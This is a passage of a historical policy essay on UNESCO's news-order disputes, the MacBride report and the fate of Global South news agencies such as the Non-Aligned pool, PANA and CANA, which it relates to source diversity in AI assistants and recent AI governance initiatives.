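John Reinhardt, who had led the American delegation, told the hearing that the words "more just and more effective" implied gradual improvement of the existing order rather than a break with it. Even so, the United States and seven allies abstained on the UNESCO resolutions that endorsed the new order by name, though the declaration itself passed by acclamation. Time's *UNESCO delegates drop a threat to curb the news* credits M'Bow, UNESCO's Director-General, with steering poorer countries away from an earlier text he had sponsored.

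The adopted text, UNESCO's *Declaration on Fundamental Principles concerning the Contribution to the Mass Media* (1978), has eleven articles. Article 2 says that journalists "must have freedom to report" and that the public should have access to diverse sources. Article 6 says it is necessary to correct inequalities in the flow of news to, from and between developing countries. Article 5 reduces the right of reply to a statement that it is "important" to disseminate the views of people who think reports about them have seriously harmed their work for peace or human rights. No editor has to print those views, and nobody hears complaints or checks whether anything has changed.

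Some critics thought even this went too far. Wolfe could not see how anyone would make the media "responsive to concerns of peoples", as Article 2 recommends, without government supervision. The *Washington Post* complained that the declaration accepted the idea that governments may "call the media tune". That was a fair objection to the principle, but in practice the declaration gave governments no new power to supervise their newspapers and no way to get better coverage abroad.

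### MacBride and Belgrade

The MacBride Commission needed a report that both Sergei Losev of TASS and the commission's American member, Elie Abel, could sign. Abel told the 1979 hearing that he would not support a report that placed new restrictions on the flow of information, and that he was ready to dissent publicly. The commission's recommendations begin by ruling out "the universal application of preconceived models" (UNESCO, *The MacBride Report 1980*, 1980). Any government could therefore welcome the report and conclude that its own system needed no reform.

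The commission sided with the Western press on licensing. Some people wanted international protection for reporters on dangerous assignments. The commissioners accepted that the danger was real but declined to propose a special status for journalists. If journalists have special rights, somebody has to decide who counts as a journalist, and could exclude critics. The commissioners argued that journalists would be fully protected only when everyone's human rights were protected.

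M'Bow then kept the recommendations out of the decisions at Belgrade in 1980 and filed them among the preparatory papers for UNESCO's plan for 1984 to 1989. Carlsson, in *The MacBride Report in the Rear-view Mirror*, reports that M'Bow was under considerable pressure and that the threat of an American withdrawal overshadowed the conference. The resolution that the delegates adopted, reprinted in the United Nations' *Questions Relating to Information* (1980), invites member states to circulate the report, study it and send in comments.

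The resolution's eleven points include something that each party to the negotiations wanted. They cover imbalance, monopoly, plurality of sources, press freedom, the responsibility of journalists and cultural identity. The delegates also called for the removal of "internal and external obstacles" to a free and better balanced flow of information, and for developed countries to show a "sincere will" to help poorer countries become able to improve their own media. All peoples were to take part in international exchanges as equals, and individuals and minorities were to have access to information.

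Both sides could accept much of this wording because each could read it differently. A minister from Tanzania could take "certain monopolies" to mean Reuters, while an American publisher could take it to mean Tanzania's state media. "Internal obstacles" could mean poor telephone lines or censorship. Nobody can say when a rich country has failed to show a sincere will. The delegates added that different countries needed different solutions. After four years of argument, they were still asking what the new order should consist of, and they asked M'Bow to arrange studies and a meeting of experts to produce specific proposals.

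The consensus was also weaker than it looked. British diplomats joined it on one of the Belgrade texts with extreme reluctance, and only because they could find no other country that would oppose the text or abstain with them. UNESCO produced eight international agreements on information and communication in the 1970s. According to Carlsson, it produced one more after 1980, on the right to communicate, and otherwise passed resolutions only on its aid programme. UNESCO later let the MacBride report go out of print, as Nordenstreng (2010) recalls, and an American publisher reprinted it in 2004.

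### Why the reform collapsed

Western editors and publishers thought that UNESCO had threatened press freedom and that they had stopped it. The Christian Science Monitor's *West's media admonish UNESCO* reports that news executives from some 20 countries met at Talloires in May 1981 and told UNESCO to "abandon attempts to regulate news content". They rejected licensing, any international code of journalistic ethics, and any special protection for journalists. They opposed special protection because a working paper for a UNESCO meeting earlier that year had proposed a commission that would issue identity cards to journalists, which the executives saw as a return to licensing under another name.

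George Dalley, a State Department official, gave the 1979 hearing a list of non-aligned demands that included a right to restrict the flow of information across borders and an international tribunal to monitor the media. Dalley was summarising his opponents' case and may have chosen its most alarming parts, but the 1976 draft shows that some governments did want powers of this kind. However, the threat to the press does not easily explain the timing of the American withdrawal. The state responsibility clause disappeared in 1978 and the MacBride Commission rejected licensing in 1980, so UNESCO was less of a danger to the press when the United States left at the end of 1984 than when the Americans were still negotiating.

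The publishers were willing to propose a standard of good conduct, and objected partly to governments writing it. In 1981 FIEJ, the international federation of newspaper publishers, issued its own *Code of Newspaper Practice*, whose introduction presents it as a direct response to UNESCO and a model for the newspaper industries of poorer countries.

The media owners' campaign against the new order cannot by itself explain why the United States left UNESCO. Nordenstreng blames the campaign for turning opinion against the new order, and calls it a "Big Lie" because the reformers had wanted to widen freedom of information by making it more balanced. American publishers and broadcasters did run a series of messages titled "Danger at the UN" that accused UNESCO of sponsoring "a coalition of tyrannies". But publishers had been lobbying since 1976, and in 1979 Jerry Friedheim of the American Newspaper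 Publishers Association told Congress that they "could not be more delighted with the receptivity" of the Carter administration. That administration was giving publishers what they wanted while staying in UNESCO and bargaining.

Nordenstreng thinks the change of government in 1981 mattered most. In his view, the Reagan administration was turning away from multilateralism, the practice of settling matters through organisations in which every country has a vote, and leaving UNESCO warned other countries that the United States would not accept being outvoted. He quotes a former official of the Carter administration who called UNESCO "the Grenada of the United Nations", after the small island the United States had invaded in 1983. This explanation fits the dates best, and it also fits the US refusal in 1982 to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

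However, the turn was selective. Under Reagan the United States remained in the agency that governs radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and negotiated there for years. Leaving a UN agency was not a new tactic either, since the United States had left the International Labour Organization in 1977, under Carter, and returned in 1980. When the Reagan administration gave notice to UNESCO in December 1983, it accused the organisation of bringing politics into nearly every subject, of hostility to free markets and a free press, and of letting its budget grow without restraint. The press was only one of these complaints, which gives some support to Nordenstreng's claim that the new order was not the main cause. Britain gave similar reasons, citing management and politics, a year later. Its reluctance at Belgrade suggests that it had long had doubts but did not want to act alone.

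The reformers' loss of oil power and need for aid, which Carlsson cites, help explain why they could not revive the campaign after 1985. These factors do not explain why the Belgrade resolution was already so weak and vague in 1980, when oil prices were near their peak and the reformers' bargaining position was about as strong as it would ever be.

The declarations were vague because the reformers needed the cooperation of the American, British and French governments to influence AP and Reuters, and those governments would only agree to texts that required nothing of their media. The reformers had enough votes in 1976 to pass a stronger declaration, but a UNESCO vote could not bind the companies. Even if the United States had stayed in UNESCO, there would have been nothing to enforce. Nordenstreng, who spent decades on the cause, concludes that its history offers "little in terms of changing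 media structures and flows", although he thinks it taught people a good deal about the media's role in the world.

### Sharing out the orbit

Governments did reach a more practical agreement about radio frequencies and satellite positions. The Belgrade resolution had asked members to work with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates both, on fairer use of them. The positions that mattered were in the geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and so stays above the same spot. Satellites that use the same frequencies interfere with one another if they are too close together, so the orbit has room for a limited number. Under the ITU's usual procedure, the first country to register a position had priority, and poorer countries feared that none would be left by the time they could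 afford a satellite. In 1976 eight countries on the equator claimed ownership of the parts of the orbit above them, without success.

Glen Robinson, who led the American delegation to the ITU's 1979 radio conference, warned that sharing out orbits and frequencies would become harder if such conferences grew more political. At conferences in 1985 and 1988, the members still agreed to set aside certain frequency bands and give every member at least one orbital position from which to serve its own territory. They left the other bands to the old procedure, so countries with satellites ready to launch kept most of what they wanted.

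This agreement succeeded where the media declarations failed because a conference can count orbital positions and hand them out. Reserving a position for Kenya took very little from American broadcasters and did not affect what they broadcast. Enforcement was also easier, since an operator that ignored the register risked interference with its own satellite. The ITU plan clearly passes the first of the three tests but does poorly on the second. Many countries never put a satellite in their reserved position because they had no money to build one. Under an older plan for broadcasting satellites, other countries' later registrations had weakened the protection of many positions so badly that a 2019 conference had to let dozens of mostly poor countries reapply with priority.

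Governments could share out some AI resources in this way, such as time on large clusters of chips. The sources used in an answer are harder to divide. A conference could set a minimum share of domestic sources for questions about each country, and researchers could measure that share, as Kerche and colleagues have already done for Latin America. But the delegates would have to decide which outlets count as legitimate sources for Venezuela or Belarus, and they would soon argue about who may judge the press, as the drafters did in 1976.

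### What journalists wrote for themselves

The UN and UNESCO had more success with principles when they let journalists write them. In the spring of 1991 they brought around sixty African journalists to Windhoek, the capital of newly independent Namibia, to discuss the future of the African press. The declaration the journalists adopted on 3 May, reprinted by the Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA), starts from the free-expression article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It calls for a press independent of both government and economic control, and for an end to "monopolies of any kind". The journalists were particularly worried about newsprint and printing presses, because a government that controlled them could silence a paper without censoring it.

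The declaration kept much of the substance of the reformers' programme, including plurality, infrastructure, training and opposition to monopoly, but dropped the role of governments as judges of content. UNESCO's General Conference endorsed it later in 1991, and the UN made 3 May World Press Freedom Day. Meetings of journalists in Asia, Latin America, the Arab world and eastern Europe adopted similar texts. Nordenstreng sees these texts as the old issues returning under a new name. Western governments had little reason to oppose a text in which African editors mostly criticised African governments.

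The effect of the Windhoek declaration is harder to judge. Private newspapers and radio stations multiplied in Africa during the 1990s, but one-party governments were falling at the same time and foreign donors were paying for new media, so the declaration may deserve only a little of the credit. It did nothing to change who supplied foreign news, but campaigners could at least quote it to their own governments, which no one managed to do with the Belgrade resolution.

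### A treaty for what states do at home

The 2005 Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions went furthest of the UNESCO texts. France and Canada, worried about Hollywood, were among its main sponsors. UNESCO's General Conference adopted it by 148 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel against, and more than 150 parties have since joined. The American government objected, much as it had in the 1970s, that states could use the convention to restrict trade and the flow of information.

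The convention is binding, but it mostly confirms what governments may do inside their own borders. They may subsidise films, reserve airtime for national programmes, support public broadcasters and take steps to keep their media diverse. It places almost no obligations on foreign companies, so its supporters did not need the consent of the US film industry or government, and the two votes against it did not matter much. Its fund for poorer countries relies on voluntary contributions.

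UNESCO's 2005 convention on cultural diversity is weak where it conflicts with trade law. Article 20 leaves the parties' obligations under other treaties unchanged. When the United States challenged China's restrictions on imported films and publications at the World Trade Organization, China cited the convention but lost most of the case in 2009. A government that wanted to require AI assistants to give space to domestic sources could also cite the convention, but it would still have to defend the rule under trade agreements and against pressure from the United States, which never joined.

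### UNESCO's rules for AI, and the American departure

UNESCO returned to setting standards with its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which all 193 of its members at the time adopted in November 2021. It covers much more than information, but two passages bear directly on assistants. Under these, governments should ensure that users have access to "a diversity of viewpoints" when automated systems select content, and should work with technology companies so that algorithmic recommendation improves "the visibility and discoverability of local content". The drafters wrote this a year before ChatGPT appeared and were probably thinking of streaming services and social media. Even so, the Recommendation comes closer than any other worldwide text on AI to demanding balanced flow.

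The recommendation is addressed to governments, and a company that makes AI assistants breaks no rule by ignoring it. UNESCO expects its members to report on their progress and helps them assess how well prepared their laws and institutions are. In 2024 eight companies signed an agreement with UNESCO to apply the recommendation in their work. Only one of them, Microsoft, makes a leading AI assistant. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI did not sign.

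The United States, where most of those companies are based, took no part in the adoption because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It rejoined in July 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026. The State Department accused UNESCO of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes" and of focusing too heavily on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which it called a globalist agenda at odds with an "America First" foreign policy. It also objected to UNESCO's admission of Palestine as a member state, which it blamed for anti-Israel rhetoric there. It did not cite AI or the media among its reasons.

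Nordenstreng's explanation of the first American exit from UNESCO fits this one better than it fit the original. In January 2026 the administration announced its withdrawal from 66 international bodies and agreements, most of which have nothing to do with information. No new information order was under discussion, and no publishers campaigned for the departure. The loss of American funding matters less than it did in 1984, when Washington paid a quarter of UNESCO's regular budget. UNESCO says the American share has fallen to about 8 per cent of its total budget. From January 2027, though, any commitments that UNESCO's members make on AI will cover China, where DeepSeek and Doubao are based, but not the United States, where ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are based.

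### The UN panel, New Delhi and Manchester

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members who review existing research and publish a yearly summary, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and others, first held in Geneva in July 2026 and due to continue in New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules, and neither deals with military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American officials have repeatedly rejected global governance of AI, so the US vote expressed a position on international institutions in general and is unlikely to have been a response to the panel's limited powers.

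Yet the United States, China and Britain were among the roughly ninety countries and international organisations that endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that same month. Non-aligned information ministers had met in the same city fifty years earlier, and the declaration shares their concern with access. Its signatories want more people and countries to have the computing power, data and skills to use AI. Unlike the ministers in 1976, they name no adversary, and the declaration relies on voluntary, non-binding frameworks. This probably explains why both the United States and China could sign it, much as the wording adopted at Belgrade explains the consensus there.

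In New Delhi, leading developers and several Indian firms made commitments of their own. They agreed to publish aggregated findings about how people use their systems and to improve tests of how well those systems work in different languages and cultures. These promises at least come from the companies that build the assistants, and better testing in Hausa or Quechua could reveal a good deal about where answers come from. But a company could keep its promise by checking grammar and accuracy without counting sources, and it faces no penalty if it does nothing.

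On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, sets out plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a better place than UNESCO to reach assistant makers, since both the United States and China belong to it. However, the proposed subjects mainly concern safety. Independent checks could in principle cover the range of sources an assistant uses, but the government has not proposed this.

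Waiting for a compact is also risky, because a government that negotiates principles before it legislates may end up with weak principles and a late law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. In Nairobi, delegates postponed a contentious text by setting up a commission, and the commission's recommendations were then postponed too.

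None of these texts requires an assistant maker to name its sources, use a minimum share of local ones or let outsiders measure either. Measuring concentrated access to knowledge is probably the most useful thing the UN bodies could do about it. The scientific panel could report each year on the domestic source share and the effective number of outlets for every major assistant in every region. The panel only reviews existing research, so someone would have to pay for the tests. But it could publish the results without any company's consent, since anyone can question an assistant and count the outlets it cites.

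The clearest demands on assistant makers come from publishers. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the World Association of News Publishers, the successor to FIEJ, launched the campaign News Integrity in the Age of AI. They want AI companies to get permission before using news content, make the original source behind an answer visible and accessible, and reflect a range of news media. FIEJ wrote its code in 1981 to stop an international body from setting standards for publishers. Its successor now wants worldwide standards for the companies that deliver publishers' news, but it has no more power to enforce them than UNESCO had over AP.

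## News agencies founded as alternatives

Unlike a declaration about the news, a new agency did not need the agreement of the American, British and French governments. From the 1960s onwards, journalists, media owners and governments founded several agencies to report on the Global South for readers there and elsewhere. They assumed that editors would use alternatives to the big four if these were available. Some editors did, but the news business favoured agencies that were already large, and most of the new ones struggled to find funding for as long as they existed.

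### The price of entry

Samarajiwa (1982) worked out what a rival news agency from the Global South would face in *Access to the Worldwide Market in News*. Samarajiwa, who had edited agency copy in a radio newsroom in Colombo, imagined an agency with its staff, head office and funding in poorer countries. It would write for newspapers there but match AP for speed, reliability and range.

An alternative agency would have to cover the whole world from its first day, because few editors would give up Reuters for a service that covered half of it. Samarajiwa put the minimum at $50 million to $60 million, plus several years of losses while sales caught up. That was a modest sum for Western companies but a great deal for governments that also had to repay debts and feed people.

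A small agency also paid more for the same things. Telephone companies leased lines at a flat rate, so a big agency with heavy traffic paid little per word. A newcomer with little traffic would have to send reports by public telex at the full commercial price, or broadcast them by radio, which was cheap but often garbled them in the tropics. It would also need to work in at least four languages. Translation would delay its stories, and editors discard a story that arrives second. Exchange rates made it cheap for AP to keep a correspondent in a poor country, but would have made it very expensive for a poor country's agency to keep one in New York.

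The new agencies' hardest obstacle was the low prices their established competitors charged. Sending a finished story to one more newspaper costs almost nothing, so the established agencies still charged each customer what it could afford, as they had in the 1850s. In 1974 an average American newspaper paid AP about $200,000 a year, *Le Monde* paid about $20,000, and a newspaper in a poor country paid $2,000 or less. Samarajiwa calls this dumping, the sale of goods abroad at prices that drive out local producers. LATIN, a Latin American regional agency, made the same complaint to the MacBride Commission and said the practice had accustomed its customers to unrealistically low rates.

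AP's low prices severely hurt new agencies, though "dumping" is perhaps an unfair word for them, since AP lost nothing on these sales and editors got the world's news for very little. If a thousand newspapers in poorer countries had each paid a new agency $2,000 a year, it would have earned $2 million a year, at a time when Reuters spent £32 million on staff alone. AP could charge so little in Nairobi because newspapers in cities like Chicago had already covered its costs, and an agency from the Global South had no comparable home market. Free AI assistants put new competitors in a similar position today, since they have to compete with a price of zero.

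A new agency from a poorer country could not easily win customers in the West. American newspapers owned AP, and newspaper groups in Britain, Australia and New Zealand owned Reuters, so buying from a rival would take business from their own company. Private capital was scarce in poorer countries, so the agency would almost certainly need government money, which would make Western editors suspect it of bias. The market for business information, which kept Reuters rich, was even harder to enter. Banks typed their prices into the Reuters Monitor system for other subscribers to read. A rival would need banks to supply prices, but banks had no reason to join a system without other banks' prices.

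Samarajiwa concluded that an alternative agency modelled on AP could never break even unless governments first changed the market. The reasoning is convincing, but some established agencies could not meet that standard either. By Samarajiwa's own account, AFP withstood cheap American and British competition in France only because the French state subsidised it and the French language gave it some protection. UPI's owner was looking for a buyer by 1980. Samarajiwa left open whether a different kind of agency might do better, and the founders of the alternatives mostly tried something different.

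### The Non-Aligned News Agencies Pool

The Non-Aligned News Agencies Pool had been running for eighteen months when the non-aligned ministers adopted it in New Delhi in 1976. It kept its costs down by gathering no news of its own. National agencies sent in items about their own countries, Yugoslavia's agency Tanjug broadcast them by radio teleprinter, and any member could use them. In *The Creation of the Non-Aligned News Agencies Pool*, Slaček Brlek (2022) uses Yugoslav archives to trace the pool's origins to Tanjug's plans for its own expansion.

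Tanjug had been the world's eighth-largest agency in 1964, with 485 staff and a budget of $1.3 million. It sent out 85,000 words a day, while AP sent out two million. It wanted a larger place in the market but could not afford many correspondents. In 1970 it had only two permanent ones in Africa, in Cairo and Nairobi. Exchanging copy with other agencies was cheaper. Tanjug gave radio receivers to agencies in countries such as Ethiopia, Mali and Bolivia, on condition that they used them to receive its service and passed a copy to the Yugoslav embassy. The Yugoslav government saw this as useful to its foreign policy but worried that other non-aligned countries would suspect it of trying to dominate the movement. Its diplomats were therefore pleased when a meeting of African and Arab agencies recommended the pool without mentioning Yugoslavia.

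The pool opened on 20 January 1975 with a statement by Sirimavo Bandaranaike, the prime minister of Sri Lanka. It carried President Tito's statement the next day, then one from another leader each day. Output grew from 8,000 words a day in 1975 to 40,000 in 1983 and 120,000 in 1992, when 103 agencies and government information services belonged to it. The 1983 output was about an eighth of one per cent of the 33 million words that the big four sent out daily in the late 1970s.

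Nobody systematically tracked how much of this material newspapers printed. The best evidence for the early period is a handful of reports from Yugoslav embassies in 1975. According to these reports, newspapers in Ghana and one in Mexico were making good use of the pool, while those in Libya and Egypt were reluctant. The Yugoslav foreign ministry admitted that it was "not even satisfied with the attitude of our own press", and said the state and the party were taking steps to change it. According to Slaček Brlek's summary of later research, a few countries supplied most of the items, newspapers in the member countries used little of the material, and those in the West used hardly any.

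The pool's contents explain much of this. Many member agencies answered to their governments and passed on official statements. A member could take a critical item as an insult, and reporting a quarrel between two members could cause a diplomatic incident. Such quarrels were common. At the New Delhi meeting, the Sudanese minister accused Libya of attempting a coup and trying to murder Sudan's president. After Egypt made peace with Israel, the other Arab states wanted to expel it from the movement, and the pool postponed its second conference in the hope that somebody else would settle the matter. Newspapers in Khartoum and Cairo had good reason to want news of these disputes, but they were unlikely to get it from the pool.

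India's role further damaged the pool. The Press Trust of India, the country's main agency, at first stayed out of it, so the Indian government sent items through its embassy in Belgrade. India then took over coordinating the pool in 1976, while Indira Gandhi was censoring the press under a state of emergency. Many Indian journalists never forgave the pool's connection with her government.

Slaček Brlek thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the Non-Aligned News Agencies Pool as a failure or a plot by autocrats. The MacBride Commission credited the pool with helping to lower transmission charges and train journalists. Even with their resources combined, its members were poor and lacked equipment and trained staff. But poverty cannot explain why editors in Yugoslavia left out stories that their own national agency sent them. The pool stopped in the mid-1990s, after Yugoslavia had broken up.

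### The Pan-African News Agency

African governments agreed in 1979 to set up the Pan-African News Agency (PANA), with headquarters in Dakar. It sent its first dispatch in May 1983. Unlike the Non-Aligned News Agencies Pool, PANA was meant to have its own correspondents. African states were supposed to fund it entirely, but many were late with their contributions, and newsrooms saw it as a mouthpiece for the governments behind it.

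In February 1993 UNESCO sent a Senegalese journalist, Babacar Fall, to prepare PANA for privatisation. Case reports in the American trade magazine *Editor & Publisher* that Fall found four correspondents and administrative salaries of $120,000 a month. Fall compared the agency to an army with "a lot of generals without troops" and recalled an internal auditor who had no money to audit. The agency was producing about 2,000 words a day, the length of four or five ordinary news stories, and on some days nothing. It reached two of its 49 affiliated countries. The telephone company had cut off the lines, which also stopped fax, telex and modem traffic, and Fall spent the first day negotiating to get them back.

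Three years later PANA was sending out more than 40,000 words a day in English and French to 38 countries. Fall had abolished the executive posts and halved the budget, while the number of correspondents had risen from four to 41. The agency had started weekly bulletins on the economy, science, the environment and sport, and was offering its service free to black-owned newspapers in the United States, hoping they would later pay. These figures seem to come from Fall, who had an interest in presenting the rescue well. If they are roughly right, much of the collapse was due to poor management, because the agency did far more with half the money.

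Case was writing at a hopeful time, when editors at Africa's new private newspapers and radio stations wanted news that did not come from a ministry. But those editors had little money, and Fall did not expect them to keep PANA alive. Fall said a news service is "unprofitable, anywhere in the world", so PANA would have to sell commercial data to businesses, such as a tobacco trader in Zimbabwe, to pay for its reporting. Reuters used the same method and was already strong in that market.

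The plan did not work for long. *Panapress dans l'agonie*, a staff appeal published in 2025 on the Senegalese news site SenePlus, describes the agency's decline. PANA went into liquidation in October 1997 and became a company, Panapress. In 2000 UNESCO and several states, above all Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, gave it enough money, the staff say, to secure its independence for at least ten years, but it was in trouble again after three. It closed its regional offices in Abidjan, Nairobi, Lagos and elsewhere, and in 2018 it closed its photo service, abandoning an archive of more than 53,000 pictures. Staff have been unpaid and on strike since December 2020. They describe the text service as nearly dead and padded with invented reports and copy from other publications.

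The staff blame Fall, who was still in charge more than thirty years after arriving to rescue the agency, and accuse him of sacking union organisers and running the company without a functioning finance department. This is one side of a bitter labour dispute, and Fall might tell it differently, but the staff are well placed to know whether they have been paid. Privatisation freed the agency from 49 governments but did not bring it enough customers, and it soon depended on large gifts from a few states.

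### The Caribbean News Agency

The founders of the Caribbean News Agency (CANA) had the smaller ambition of letting neighbouring islands hear about each other. Until the mid-1970s Reuters sold the islands this news. Freelance reporters on the islands telexed copy to London, where editors worked on it and sent it back to newspapers sometimes less than a hundred miles from the event. Gordon, in *The media…Media Impact on Caribbean Integration*, calls the arrangement an absurdity of colonialism. Gordon managed the *Trinidad Express*, helped to found CANA and chaired it for years.

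Caribbean heads of government proposed a regional news agency in 1967, but creating one took eight years of argument. The region's media market was so small that the agency would need government-owned stations as customers and probably as owners, and private publishers feared that politicians would use it for propaganda. The *Gleaner* in Jamaica refused to join for that reason, though it relented within a year. The founders settled on mixed ownership, with privately owned media holding 54 per cent of the shares and government-owned media 46 per cent, spread among fifteen shareholders, according to *The Evolution of CANA and the Role of the Regional Media* (Sanders, 2006). The Caribbean News Agency (CANA) started in January 1976 with 27 newspapers and broadcasters in 13 countries as clients.

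The *Gleaner*'s fears had some basis. Gordon alleges that Guyana's government tried to take control of the agency at the outset by combining the votes of Guyanese and Jamaican state media behind its own candidate for chairman, and that a Barbadian editor found out in time. If this is true, the private majority mattered. Governments kept complaining about the coverage, but Harry Mayers, the first general manager, did not give in.

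Mayers had been Reuters' Caribbean editor, and Reuters had lent the agency Mayers's services during the changeover. CANA continued to take world news from Reuters, partly, its general manager said, because no other agency covered cricket properly. This avoided nearly all the costs that Samarajiwa had calculated, because CANA needed reporters only on a few islands and in Guyana and Belize. The old Reuters service had carried 3,000 words a day, and Gordon says CANA raised that to 20,000. That was half of what the entire non-aligned pool was sending out in 1983, although the region had only a few million people.

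CANA's owners were also its main customers, which became a problem when it needed capital in the 1980s. They could not afford to invest more or to pay higher rates, and high telecommunications charges made the service expensive to deliver. Support from UNESCO and the West German government kept it operating. As that support ran out in the 1990s, donors suggested merging CANA's commercial operations with those of the Caribbean Broadcasting Union, and the two formed the Caribbean Media Corporation.

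In January 2002 the new company suspended its services and laid off 50 of its 54 staff. Richards, Lee and Neufville found that some governments had already withdrawn and that one bureau chief had gone unpaid for months. Reuters and AP were moving back into the region, and the BBC was giving most of its Caribbean programmes to local stations free. The closure alarmed editors as far away as New York, where weeklies for Caribbean readers depended on CANA for news from home. Gordon says technology forced the agency out of business. The internet did give people other ways to get regional news, but the owners had been unable to pay even before the internet.

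By 2006 the company was supplying news again and testing a cable channel for Caribbean people abroad, though Sanders doubted that a news service alone could survive. Sanders and Gordon had both been CANA directors, so their praise of its influence deserves somewhat less weight. The reaction of customers who lost the service is better evidence that people used it.

### Background reports and shared pictures

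Roberto Savio, an Italian journalist, and Pablo Piacentini, an Argentine political scientist, founded Inter Press Service (IPS) in 1964 as a non-profit cooperative of journalists, according to SourceWatch's *Inter Press Service*. They first wanted to fill an information gap between Europe and Latin America, and the agency later widened its scope to the whole Global South. *An inquiry into how Inter Press Service Africa makes alternative news* describes the agency's purpose as reversing a flow of news that comes mainly from the North and reflects the North's interests.

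IPS journalists write features and analysis, often about development. Newspapers can still use an article about land reform if it arrives an hour after AP's, so IPS could operate without the fastest lines and computers. It did need outside support, and much of its money has come from UN bodies, governments and foundations interested in the subjects it covers. IPS has outlived the pool, and its reporters covered the collapse of CANA. But an editor who prints an IPS analysis of a coup has usually learned of the coup from one of the big agencies. A service like IPS can therefore improve a newspaper's foreign pages without making the newspaper less dependent on those agencies.

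Broadcasters also tried to share news by exchanging film. The European Broadcasting Union has long run a daily exchange among its members, and in the 1980s it began to work with similar bodies elsewhere as a direct result of the dispute at UNESCO. Carlsson cites a study by the Danish scholar Stig Hjarvard, who found that less than 4 per cent of the exchange's material in 1991 came from this cooperation with news organisations in the Global South. The figure is based on who supplied the film, so footage shot in those countries by a European crew would not count towards it.

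Some of the shortfall came from a lack of material that would interest European viewers. Hjarvard also found that governments had done little to help. The limited cooperation happened because journalists wanted it, despite national policies. The Europeans regularly took news only from Asia.

Asia's own exchange, Asiavision, has lasted since the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union (ABU) launched it in 1984. ABU says members now exchange more than 17,600 stories a year, or about 48 a day. Asiavision works by barter, as the non-aligned pool did, so barter probably did not ruin the pool. Television stations need pictures, and film of a flood in Bangladesh is useful whoever shot it, while a ministry's written account is much less useful. It also costs a station little to share film already shot for its own bulletin. ABU gives no figures for how many of the stories its members broadcast.

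### States that kept paying

Two organisations from outside the West built worldwide news networks, both with continuing government funding. Al Jazeera began broadcasting in Arabic in 1996 with money from the emir of Qatar. It hired many journalists from a recently closed Arabic channel that the BBC had run with a Saudi partner. During the American war in Afghanistan in 2001, Western networks rebroadcast its pictures from Kabul. *News agencies as news sources* lists it with CNN, Sky News and BBC World among the satellite networks that made news available at any hour, in Al Jazeera's case from Arab points of view.

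Writing before Al Jazeera's English-language channel opened in 2006, Carlsson considered the network a success in the Arab world but not a major source outside it. Its reach has grown since then. It has reported at length on conflicts and opposition movements that Arab state broadcasters avoided, though critics find it much gentler on Qatar. Because it is a television network, it reaches viewers directly and did not have to persuade the editors who left the pool's copy unused.

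Xinhua, China's state news agency, already ranked above Tanjug in 1964. It now has bureaus in well over a hundred countries and offers its copy cheaply or free to many newspapers in Africa and Asia. The Soviet Union offered TASS copy on similar terms. *Reshaping the News* (1985), a declassified CIA paper, reports that Liberia's national agency could subscribe to TASS for $1,000 a year, when AFP cost $23,000. TASS also provided radio receivers, spare parts and training. In return, Sierra Leone and Guinea-Bissau agreed to favour its reports on the Soviet Union over those of Western agencies.

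The CIA had an interest in making Soviet influence look large, but its examples suggest how state money can change an agency's purpose. A newspaper that could not afford Reuters got foreign news from TASS, along with material Moscow wanted Liberians to read. Low prices had a limited effect, since most national agencies still preferred Western copy. Something similar may be true of Xinhua, whose output is much easier to measure than its use.

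### Ownership, money and the home market

The table sets out who owned each alternative, who paid for it and what became of it.

| Organisation | Owner | Main sources of money | Evidence of use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-aligned pool | Run by member agencies, many of them state-controlled | Yugoslavia and other member states | Scattered reports, mostly poor | Stopped in the mid-1990s |
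| PANA | African states; a company from 1997 | Member states, then gifts and some sales | 2 countries in 1993, 38 in 1996 | Staff on strike since 2020 |
| CANA | Private media 54%, state media 46% | Subscribers, UNESCO, West Germany | 27 clients at launch; others later relied on it | Suspended in 2002, later resumed in a merged company |
| IPS | Journalists' cooperative | Donors and subscribers | No comparable count | Still publishing |
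| Asiavision | Asian and Pacific broadcasters | Members | 17,600 stories exchanged a year | Still running |
| Al Jazeera | Qatar | Qatar | Large audience, above all in Arabic | Still running |
| Xinhua | Chinese state | Chinese state | Wide distribution, use unclear | Still running |

All seven agencies produced news for years, and few of UNESCO's resolutions on the media achieved as much. How much their news was used varied far more. State ownership clearly harmed the pool and PANA, since editors expected propaganda from them and often received it. But Panapress kept failing after it left government ownership, and CANA collapsed while still independent. AFP took money from the French state throughout the dispute and had customers all over the world. Ownership seems to have affected editors' trust in an agency more than the agency's survival. Even trust depended less on who the owners were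 than on whether they would tolerate unwelcome news.

The agencies needed money to survive, particularly money that arrived every year. France, China and Qatar treated news as a permanent expense, whereas PANA's members paid irregularly and CANA's donors eventually withdrew. More money would not have helped every agency. In 1993 PANA was spending most of its effort on administrators, and the money from 2000 was gone in three years. Even a much larger budget would not have enabled the pool's members to report on one another's coups.

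The home market is the most convincing explanation if we distinguish between the two things it gave the big agencies, people who wanted the news and customers who could pay for it. Caribbean editors wanted news of neighboring islands but could not pay what it cost. Al Jazeera found an audience in some twenty countries that share a language, and Qatar paid in place of customers. The pool had governments that wanted coverage, but very few editors had asked for its reports. Even a rich market did not guarantee success, as UPI showed. An agency that lacks money can look for a patron if it has willing readers, but without them it can offer a patron little except propaganda.

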